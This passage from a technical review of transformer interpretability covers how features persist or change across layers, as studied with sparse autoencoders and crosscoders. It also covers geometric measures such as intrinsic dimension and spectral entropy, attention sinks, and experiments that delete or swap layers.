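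Some latents changed very little. One for panic had a counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 from each layer to the next. Others looked like combinations of earlier latents. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 almost never fired unless two latents at layer 1 did, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, particularly in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate, though an AND gate must also fire whenever both its inputs are on, and this result doesn't show that the Estonia latent does. They also compare a latent for "Life" to an OR gate because it fired whenever either of two earlier latents did, though it might also have fired when neither did.

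A latent counted as passed on if some latent at the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. By this standard, more than half of the latents at each layer disappeared or were new, and the share reached 80% in the later layers. This seems to contradict the results for Gemma, where late layers mostly carried features forward.

| Study | Model | Test of continuity | Early layers | Late layers |
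|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | matched latents have the same description | almost no continuity | more continuity after layer 10 |
| Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | closest latent in the earlier stream is active | many latents with no active match | more latents carried forward |
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | correlation of at least 0.95 | over half appear or disappear | about 80% appear or disappear |

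The Gemma and GPT-2 results come from different tests as well as different models. A latent that narrows from "evidence" to "evidence in court" could keep an active match in the Gemma test, but in the GPT-2 test it would count as one latent disappearing and another appearing. Much of the turnover in GPT-2 may therefore be specialisation.

A feature's apparent disappearance could also reflect gaps in the dictionaries. To check, Balcells and colleagues looked for vanished features in the part of the next layer's state that its dictionary did not reconstruct, and found no sign of them. But they searched only along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed features whose directions had changed. When they ablated latents, the correlations only weakly predicted the effect on the next layer.

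### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the residual stream of all layers. Each latent has the same number and direction in every layer, so no matching is needed. If features persist in the stream, a latent should switch on at some layer and stay on.

Instead, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured this by treating a latent's activations as a distribution over layers. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j(t, l)$ on token $t$ at layer $l$, that layer's share is

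$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(t, l)}{\sum_{l'} h_j(t, l')}.$$

Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. The variance of the layer at which it fires is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. In the trained dictionaries, this variance was about a hundred times greater over many tokens than for a single token. In larger models, latents were active at more layers, and neighbouring layers had more similar states.

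Features changing direction between layers could explain this result, because a dictionary with fixed directions needs a new latent whenever a feature rotates far enough. Lawson and colleagues first applied a tuned lens to each layer's state to correct for rotation, and the pattern stayed much the same. But a tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it may not line up features that affect the output only indirectly. The dictionary also allowed only 32 active latents per state, so a small change in the state could cause one latent to replace another with a similar meaning.

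### Crosscoders and cross-layer superposition

Several layers can each write part of the same feature. If the neurons involved also help represent other features, researchers call this cross-layer superposition.

Lindsey and colleagues developed crosscoders partly to find such features. A crosscoder reads the activations $x_l$ of all the chosen layers, computes one list of latent activations $f$, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

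$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l x_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^l f + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_l \|x_l - \hat{x}_l\|^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|d_i^l\|,$$

where $d_i^l$ is latent $i$'s decoder direction at layer $l$. The second term charges for each active latent according to the total length of its decoder directions. Because each layer has its own direction, a crosscoder can represent a rotating feature with a single latent. It treats activations at different layers as the same feature if they occur on the same inputs.

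Crosscoders also need fewer latents than separate dictionaries for each layer when features persist across layers. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features last for five layers each and a third lasts for three. Separate dictionaries would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three.

Preliminary experiments from 2024 compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate dictionaries. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder achieved a considerably lower loss, so the layers must share a good deal of structure. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate dictionaries to reach the same loss.

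A latent's decoder directions were typically longest at one layer and shorter before and after it, often tapering gradually. Many latents had sizeable decoder directions at most or all layers. The directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where the feature remained strong. In a separate experiment on a single MLP, features present both before and after it often had quite different directions in the two places. This suggests that MLPs pass many features on in new directions, which would make them hard to follow by cosine similarity.

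Lindsey and colleagues didn't regard the gradual rise and fall as proof of cross-layer superposition. They also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers and varied the window's width. The loss changed smoothly with the width and showed no typical number of layers that features span.

### How many layers a crosscoder latent uses

Long decoder directions at many layers show that a latent helps to rebuild those layers, but not that it reads information from them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. For each latent $i$, they give every layer a score $s_{i,l}$ and define coherence as

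$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l s_{i,l}}{\max_l s_{i,l}}.$$

With $L$ layers, a latent's coherence ranges from 1, if only one layer has a nonzero score, to $L$, if all layers score equally. For norm coherence, a layer's score is the length of the latent's decoder direction at that layer. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when the crosscoder's input from that layer is set to zero.

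The crosscoders covered eight points in the middle layers of each model. If a latent has eight decoder directions of equal length, its norm coherence is 8. If removing the layers one at a time changes its activation by 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the sum is 2 and the maximum is 1, so its functional coherence is 2. In Pythia 410M, the average norm coherence of a standard crosscoder was above 7, and the average functional coherence was about 2. (A coherence of 2 doesn't have to mean two layers, since one score of 1 and seven of 1/7 would give the same result.)

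If a feature persists unchanged in the residual stream, a crosscoder can read it at one layer and still use it to rebuild all eight. Low functional coherence therefore need not be a failure to learn cross-layer features, although Demou and colleagues regard it as one. One latent for digits had a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. Digits could well be readable at every layer, in which case the latent would only need to read one.

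There is better evidence that standard crosscoders learn poor latents. Demou and colleagues tested how well latents could classify texts by properties such as news topic or programming language. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, out of 100.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | With factorization | With factorization and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
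| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The last two columns show their proposed remedy. Factorization stops the crosscoder from learning each layer's weights independently. It builds the encoder weight for coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $l$ from three small matrices,

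$$E_{j,i,l} = \text{Tr}(A_j B_i C_l),$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same structure. Because all latents share the matrix $C_l$ for a layer, their patterns across layers have to come from a common stock.

During training, masking sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. The chance of keeping all eight is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favors latents that read several.

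In Pythia 410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with factorization alone, and adding masking roughly doubled it. In Gemma, the most coherent latents of the masked crosscoder included detectors for US states and for negative emotions. A language model judged that 3,319 of the masked crosscoder's latents represented meanings rather than surface patterns, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. But this comparison doesn't separate the effects of masking and factorization. Masking also lowered every model's scores in the classification test, so the best classifiers came from training that had no incentive to spread latents over layers.

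It's unclear whether masking finds distributed features or creates them. The masked crosscoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the unmasked ones, so the information they read must be available at several layers. But the residual stream carries copies of a feature forward, and masking rewards a latent for reading several copies in case some are masked. Functional coherence would therefore rise even if one layer had produced the feature alone. Researchers can't distinguish this from joint production by several layers using reconstruction and classification scores. They would have to intervene on the layers' contributions, or at least train the crosscoder on what each layer writes instead of on the accumulated stream.

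### Training latents to predict their successors

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, kept a separate dictionary for each layer but trained its latents to predict those of the next. The method encodes a state as a few active latents, decodes them into a prediction of the next layer's state, and encodes that prediction with the next layer's dictionary. Training minimises

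$$\|\hat{z}_{l+1} - z_{l+1}\|^2,$$

the difference between the predicted latents and those computed from the true state. After a round of ordinary pretraining, the last layer's dictionary learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. Training then proceeds backwards, one layer at a time, with the later dictionaries fixed.

To measure how closely neighbouring layers correspond, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the encoder directions at the next layer, which compares what the latent writes with what the next layer's latents read. They then calculated the share of each latent's total connection strength that went to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 0.23 for ordinary SAEs, 0.34 for cross-layer transcoders (which imitate the MLPs), 0.37 for crosscoders and 0.55 for the sparse-to-sparse method. It was only 0.21 for dictionaries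 that shared one encoder across all layers, so numbering latents the same way in every layer isn't enough to make them correspond.

The sparse-to-sparse method had the highest share in all eight models tested, but the researchers acknowledge that its training rewards almost the same thing. They put more weight on interventions. On average, removing the method's most active latents changed the model's output more than removing those of the strongest competing method, though not in Pythia 160M. This suggests that the latents matter to the output, but it doesn't show that the links between them match the model's own computation.

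The researchers followed chains of links in GPT-2 Large and found that a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into separate latents for the content and the speaker, while in another chain latents for attribution merged. A latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor. The GPT-2 small study found the same kinds of change by counting joint firings. Sparse-to-sparse dictionaries are less suitable for counting how often these changes happen, because training favours latents that predict the next layer's latents, so a dictionary may leave out features that the model uses once and then drops.

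## Geometry of the representations across depth

Matching latents across layers depends on which latents the dictionaries happened to learn. Geometric statistics avoid this problem because they need neither dictionaries nor labels. Researchers run a model on a set of texts, collect the states at each layer and treat them as a cloud of points. They then measure properties of the cloud's shape, such as how many dimensions it fills, and plot them against depth.

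### Three ways to measure a cloud of states

Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare lens vectors between layers, but it also works on the states themselves. For each layer, we make a table of the similarity between every pair of states, for example their dot product, and centre its rows and columns. If $k^{(i)}_{ab}$ is the resulting entry for states $a$ and $b$ at layer $i$, the CKA of layers $i$ and $j$ is

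$$\frac{\sum_{a,b} k^{(i)}_{ab}\, k^{(j)}_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} \big(k^{(i)}_{ab}\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} \big(k^{(j)}_{ab}\big)^2}}.$$

CKA is essentially a correlation between the two tables, and it is near 0 if they are unrelated. Neighbouring layers usually have high CKA because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If the states changed at a steady pace, CKA would decline smoothly as layers got further apart. Distinct blocks of similar layers suggest that the states change faster at some depths than at others.

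Spectral entropy measures how evenly the states spread over different directions. We stack the states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and find its singular values $\sigma_j$. Each $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared length of the states along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_j$ for that direction's share of the whole,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

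If four directions have equal shares, $H = \ln 4$. Taking the exponential gives a number of dimensions, $e^H = 4$, which is one version of the effective rank. If one direction has almost the whole total, $H$ is near 0 and $e^H$ is near 1.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a state can differ from its close neighbours. A curve that winds through a large space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many directions it passes through. Estimators use the distances between neighbours. If we double the radius around a point, we take in about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many in a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. In a high-dimensional cloud, the second-nearest neighbour is therefore only slightly further away than the nearest. Levina and Bickel's estimator from 2004 takes the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ from a point $x$ to its $k$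 nearest neighbours and calculates

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, the estimated intrinsic dimension is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.4. If they are at distances 1 and 1.1, it is about 10.5. Estimates from single points are very noisy, so researchers combine them over thousands of points.

These statistics stay the same if a layer rotates all the states together, even though every feature then has a new direction. Two layers can therefore have equal entropy and intrinsic dimension while representing entirely different features.

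### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Valeriani, Doimo and Cuturello (2023) found in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* that intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers of protein and image transformers, then fell sharply in the intermediate layers. The layers at the end of this first peak expressed the meaning of the data best.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B, which all have 32 layers. They recorded the state at the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a general training corpus, using 10,000 passages for each estimate. The estimated dimension was in the tens, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In four models, the dimension began to peak around layer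 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the end.

When the researchers shuffled the words of the source texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer. In Pythia's published checkpoints, the peak grew over the course of training. So the peak depends on both coherent text and a trained model.

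Cheng and colleagues also compared each state's neighbours at different layers. They found a state's nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up its rank among the state's neighbours at another. Their measure is $2\bar r/N$, where $\bar r$ is the average rank and $N$ is the number of states. It is near 0 when the neighbourhoods agree and near 1 when they are unrelated. States that were close together at the dimension peak tended to be far apart at the first layer, so the model had regrouped the passages by something other than their last token. Probes for syntax and meaning also began to do fairly well around this depth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first processes meaning during the peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had placed this processing in the valley after the peak.

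The peak probably doesn't reflect a real increase in dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note that nearly all networks are built from Lipschitz functions, which can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can bend a line into a curve but can't turn it into a filled square. They prove that, as a result, the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Yet estimates do increase, including in their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The estimators are known to underestimate high dimensions, and researchers have often treated the estimates as lower bounds that are still good enough for comparing layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that these comparisons fail too, because the estimates increase between layers even though the true dimension can't.

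The theorem doesn't apply directly to the state at a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. Even so, the peak can't be taken literally. There are only finitely many 20-token passages, so the possible states at any layer form a finite set of points, which strictly has dimension 0. An estimate in the tens can only describe how the states are spaced at the scale of the sample. The shuffling and training results show that this spacing changes with what the model has learned, but they don't show that the model adds independent features in the middle layers and later removes them.

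### Text embeddings from the middle layers

A text embedding is one vector for a whole text, which software can use to search, cluster or classify documents. Developers often take it from a language model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (which uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention) on 32 embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

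Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard low-level noise but keep the information the tasks need, while the last layer is too specialised for its training objective. They support this with prompt entropy, which is spectral entropy computed over the tokens of a single prompt. In Pythia 410M, prompt entropy fell steeply in the middle layers and then recovered, a pattern known as a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models.

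But a compression valley doesn't seem to be necessary for good embeddings in the middle layers. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's changed little with depth, yet their intermediate layers also gave better embeddings than their last ones. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that run the same layers repeatedly. These models didn't consistently compress their states, but probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions still did best at the same stage as in an ordinary model.

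Skean and colleagues also correlated several statistics with embedding performance across the layers of Pythia 410M. The correlations were strongest for two measures of how similar a text's state remains after random typos, and for a measure of how sharply the states turn from one token to the next. These correlations are weak evidence about causes, since any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be correlated over 24 layers.

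They attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Of five image transformers, only the autoregressive one had a valley and its best layers in the middle. But Mamba is also autoregressive, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation. Within Pythia's layers, the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers were only mildly compressed, and entropy dropped markedly when the model added them to the residual stream. We would expect this if the stream already contained something very large.

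### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many transformers, the first token's state develops massive activations, which are a few coordinates that grow to thousands of times their typical size. This token usually only marks the beginning of the text, but many attention heads direct most of their attention to it, which makes it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing to contribute has to attend to some token. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

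A small example shows how one very long vector affects spectral entropy. Suppose a prompt has five tokens whose states are at right angles to one another, the first with length 100 and the other four with length 1. The squared lengths sum to 10,004, so the first token accounts for 10,000/10,004 ≈ 99.96% of the total.

| States included | Largest share | Entropy $H$ | Effective rank $e^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
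| All five | 99.96% | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| The four of length 1 | 25% | 1.386 | 4 |
| All five, rescaled to length 1 | 20% | 1.609 | 5 |

The entropy of the full set is almost zero, although the other four tokens fill four dimensions as evenly as possible. The last row is also relevant because, in most current models, Norm rescales each position's state before a sublayer uses it. This removes much of the difference in length that produces the low entropy before later layers use the states.

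Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other states line up with the first. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M/R + \alpha}{M/R + 1}.$$

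In the example, $M/R = 2{,}500$ and $\alpha = 0$, so $p_1$ is at least 2,500/2,501, again 99.96%. When $M$ is much larger than $R$, the entropy has to be low whatever the other tokens represent.

The researchers then measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems. The first token's state typically became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer somewhere in layers 0 to 5. At the same depth, entropy fell sharply and the share of heads using the first token as a sink rose to nearly 100%. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's state had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads.

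In Llama 3 8B, the first layer's MLP produces the massive activation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated this MLP's output at the first token, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. The massive activation at this single token, which has no content, therefore caused most of the compression valley in this model. This makes it hard to interpret the valley as a sign that the middle layers condense the text's meaning.

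### Mix, compress and refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless use these results to build a theory of what layers do at different depths. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information between tokens. From about 20% to 85%, the massive activation compresses the representation and attention sinks largely stop the mixing. In the last 15%, the other tokens' states grow until the first token's state is less than ten times as long as theirs. Many heads then attend to the current or previous token, and the model refines its prediction.

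The evidence that attention changes is stronger than the evidence that compression is a way of processing information. A head that attends mostly to a token with a near-zero value vector moves little information, so attention sinks do limit mixing. But the theorem does not show whether the remaining tokens lose detail. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would test this more directly.

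The theory is also meant to explain why the best layer depends on the task. Embedding performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, but next-token prediction, which the researchers measured with the logit lens, improved through the last layer. On multiple-choice science questions, linear probes did best in the middle layers, while the logit lens's accuracy barely rose until about halfway. Part of this difference must come from the readouts, since the logit lens misses answers that aren't yet in the output's coordinates.

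*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same surge in token vector lengths and drop in effective rank at layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on DNA. It recommends taking embeddings from layer 10, just before the compression, which complicates the link between compression and embeddings. That choice was based partly on geometry and numerical precision, so it isn't a clean test of which layer is most useful.

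The pattern also varies between models. In Gemma 7B, all the token vectors start out long, and all but the first then shrink, which leaves the first dominant. In some models, attention sinks remained after an ablation removed the compression. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks in some models that differ from the one at the first token. According to Blayney and colleagues, Llama-type models can also mix a lot of information in their middle layers.

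### Why a peak and a valley can coincide

The middle layers appear to have both unusually many dimensions and unusually few. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found low entropy in the same two models, so differences between models can't explain the conflict. The two studies measured different sets of points in different ways.

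| | Prompt entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the cloud | every token of one prompt | the last token of each of 10,000 prompts |
| Quantity measured | share of squared length in each direction | ratios of distances between near neighbours |
| The very long first token | dominates the result | not in the sample |
| Middle layers | low | high |

Prompt entropy and the dimension estimates probably conflict mostly because they use different tokens. Prompt entropy includes the first token, while the dimension estimates compare only the last tokens of different prompts. A model can therefore have one enormous state at the start of every prompt and still have very different last-token states for different prompts.

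The effective rank and the estimated dimension could also differ for the same points. Suppose points are scattered evenly over a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, centred on the origin. The long direction accounts for 99.99% of their total squared length, so the effective rank is close to 1. But if the points are dense enough, their nearest neighbours lie in both directions, so the estimated dimension is about 2.

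Using one vector per prompt doesn't always remove the effect of the first token. If that vector is an average over all tokens, the first token's massive activation adds nearly the same large vector to every prompt's average, so the entropy will still be low unless researchers subtract the mean. Neighbour distances would hardly change, since every point shifts by nearly the same vector.

The peak and the valley can also start at different layers. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer already produces the massive activation, while the dimension peak starts several layers later, so the peak and the valley are unlikely to reflect a single change in what the model does.

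### Three phases in the maps between layers

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied how the states change between layers by fitting a matrix $T_i$ that best predicts the centred states at layer $i+1$ from those at layer $i$. They then counted the singular values of $T_i$ that exceeded a set fraction of the largest. They also call this count effective rank, but it describes the fitted map, not the cloud of states. The table shows some results for the 12 layers of GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions. The last column is the part of the next state that the linear map failed to predict, presumably in percent.

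| Layer | Effective rank of the map | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 683 | 10.89 |
| 1 | 740 | 8.92 |
| 2 | 728 | 10.90 |
| 3 | 323 | 15.33 |
| 6 | 419 | 18.52 |
| 9 | 628 | 25.36 |
| 11 | 756 | 38.40 |

Fu and colleagues divide the network into three stages, which are feature extraction, compression and specialisation. They report that comparing the layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA) also shows three blocks. The rank falls by more than half between layers 2 and 3, which supports a boundary there. It then rises gradually, with no obvious place for a second boundary. Llama 3.2 1B and a small DeepSeek model showed milder compression, and RoBERTa, a bidirectional model like BERT, kept a high rank throughout.

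The result also depends on the assumption that the maps are linear. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that allows nonlinear relationships, the effective rank stayed high at every layer, with no dip in the middle.

They label layers 3 and 4 of GPT-2 "syntax analysis" and layers 5 and 6 "semantic core", but they took these roles from earlier work, including Tenney and colleagues' probes of BERT. The labels are therefore not independent evidence for a linguistic pipeline, and a rank of 323 does not indicate whether a layer is processing syntax or arithmetic.

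A direction's share of the variation doesn't determine its importance to later layers. In the imaginary three-layer network, suppose that A ranged from −100 to 100 across inputs after layer 1, while B ranged only from 1 to 2. More than 99.9% of the squared length would lie along A. Deleting B would barely change the spectral entropy, but the model could not produce the correct token without it.

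## Removing, skipping and swapping layers

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a layer is to run the model without it. Researchers do this to learn what layers contribute and to make models smaller and faster. They have found that they can remove most layers, one at a time, with little effect on the next-token prediction. It is harder to tell whether the model makes little use of those layers.

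### Deletion, swaps and measures of damage

To delete layer $l$, researchers pass its input on unchanged, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$. This has the same effect as setting the outputs of both sublayers to zero, so deletion is also called layer skipping or zero ablation. To swap two neighbouring layers, they run layer $l+1$ before layer $l$.

A swap tests whether the order of the layers matters. In the imaginary three-layer network, layer 2 is idle, so we can leave it out and swap layers 1 and 3. Layer 3 then runs before there is any B to convert, so the network ends at (1, 2, 0), without the C it needs for the correct token. If the two layers had worked on unrelated features, the swap would have changed nothing.

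To measure the damage, researchers compare the altered model's predictions with the original's. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement is simpler. It is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

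A deletion can have a large effect by one of these measures and a small effect by the other. Suppose a deletion changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the top token changes. If it instead changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.55, but the top token stays the same. Neither measure depends on whether the original prediction was right.

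The method comes from work on image networks. In 2016 Veit and colleagues found that ResNets, which have residual connections like those of transformers, keep working when a layer is missing, while networks without such connections don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a language model. Deleting the first layer was very harmful, but deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

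### The four-stage hypothesis

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers to look for differences between early, middle and late layers. They tested every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers each, on one million tokens of text from the Pile, a large training corpus. With a layer deleted or swapped, and without any retraining, the models' top prediction matched the intact model's 72% to 95% of the time.

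That range presumably leaves out the first layer. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and made the predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged. Deleting or swapping the layers in between did little harm, and swapping neighbouring layers did less than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations can run in either order.

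GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers also tend to be smaller. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B have about the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, so deleting one layer removes about twice as much of the Pythia model.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed that language models process text in four stages.

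| Stage | Proposed role | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine nearby tokens into words and names | deletions and swaps are very harmful; attention is mostly local |
| Feature engineering | build up features from context | probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidate next tokens | prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
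| Residual sharpening | remove features and candidates that the model no longer needs | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

The evidence for detokenization includes a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to the last one. Early heads in general also direct more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. Csordás and colleagues point out that this decline is ambiguous, since later heads might be attending to tokens further back or spreading their attention over more tokens.

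Prediction ensembling begins at about the midpoint of the network. Prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few tokens, appear there and are most common about 85% of the way through. Lad and colleagues think of these neurons as an ensemble whose combined output helps predict the next token, so that no single neuron is essential. To test this, they trained probes on some of the most active prediction and suppression neurons to detect whether the next token would end in "ing". Probes that read several neurons did better than probes that read one. But a probe with more inputs will usually do better, whether or not the model itself combines the neurons' outputs.

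The name "residual sharpening" doesn't fit every model. In some Pythia models, the logit lens shows the prediction becoming less certain in the final layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons sometimes sharpen the prediction and sometimes correct overconfidence.

The deletions and swaps alone support at most three regions: a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The boundary halfway through the robust region comes mainly from the logit lens and the neuron counts, which can both miss predictions that aren't yet in the output's coordinates. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and say that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once. Their measurements are averages over many tokens, so some kinds of token, such as names that require factual recall, may not go through the same stages.

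Other interventions confirm that the middle is robust. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel, and found the middle layers surprisingly uniform. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) shuffled stretches of neighbouring layers, which raised perplexity significantly only when the stretch included early layers or the last two. It also ran pairs of neighbouring layers in parallel. If $f_k(h)$ is what layer $k$ writes when its input is $h$, this replaces the usual two steps with

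$$h_{k+2} \approx h_k + f_k(h_k) + f_{k+1}(h_k),$$

so the second layer of the pair no longer sees what the first has written. Pairs worked well and groups of three less well. Middle layers therefore depend only loosely on their immediate neighbours. They could still have quite different functions, since layers that work on unrelated features would also tolerate being run together.

### Which later layers use the output

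The final prediction alone doesn't show which layers relied on a missing layer. Csordás and colleagues looked for these dependencies in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, and most of their main results are for Llama 3.1 70B.

They began by measuring how much each layer changes the residual stream, without intervening. The relative contribution of layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}{\|h_l\|}.$$

The size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, so an addition of the same size is a smaller fraction of it. But that growth is gradual and wouldn't explain a sudden drop.

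They also measured the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the state it receives. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens features already in that state, a negative value suggests that it erases them, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new. The similarity was near zero for the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It became positive around the middle.

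This interpretation is only a rough guide, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. If the state is (1, 1) and a layer adds (1, −1), the layer doubles one existing feature and erases the other, but the cosine similarity is 0, which would suggest that the layer added a new feature.

Next they skipped each layer $s$ in turn and measured how much the contribution of every later layer $l$ changed. If $\bar h$ denotes the states in the run without layer $s$, the relative change is

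$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same vector whether or not layer $s$ is present. If layer $l$ normally adds (2, 0) but adds (1, 0) when layer $s$ is missing, the value is 0.5.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a network changed the outputs of many later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position. The researchers conclude that late layers do important work on the final prediction, mostly independently of one another.

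In a variant of the test, they skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effects at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect there, except for a few layers near the top. The logit lens also began to approach the final prediction about halfway through the network. Both results are consistent with the first half gathering information that later tokens can use and the second half refining the current prediction.

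Part of this contrast follows from the architecture. A layer's output can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it. A layer at a relative depth of 0.9 has few layers above it. The last layer has none, so its output can't influence the processing of later tokens. But the architecture alone doesn't explain why the effect falls so abruptly near the middle.

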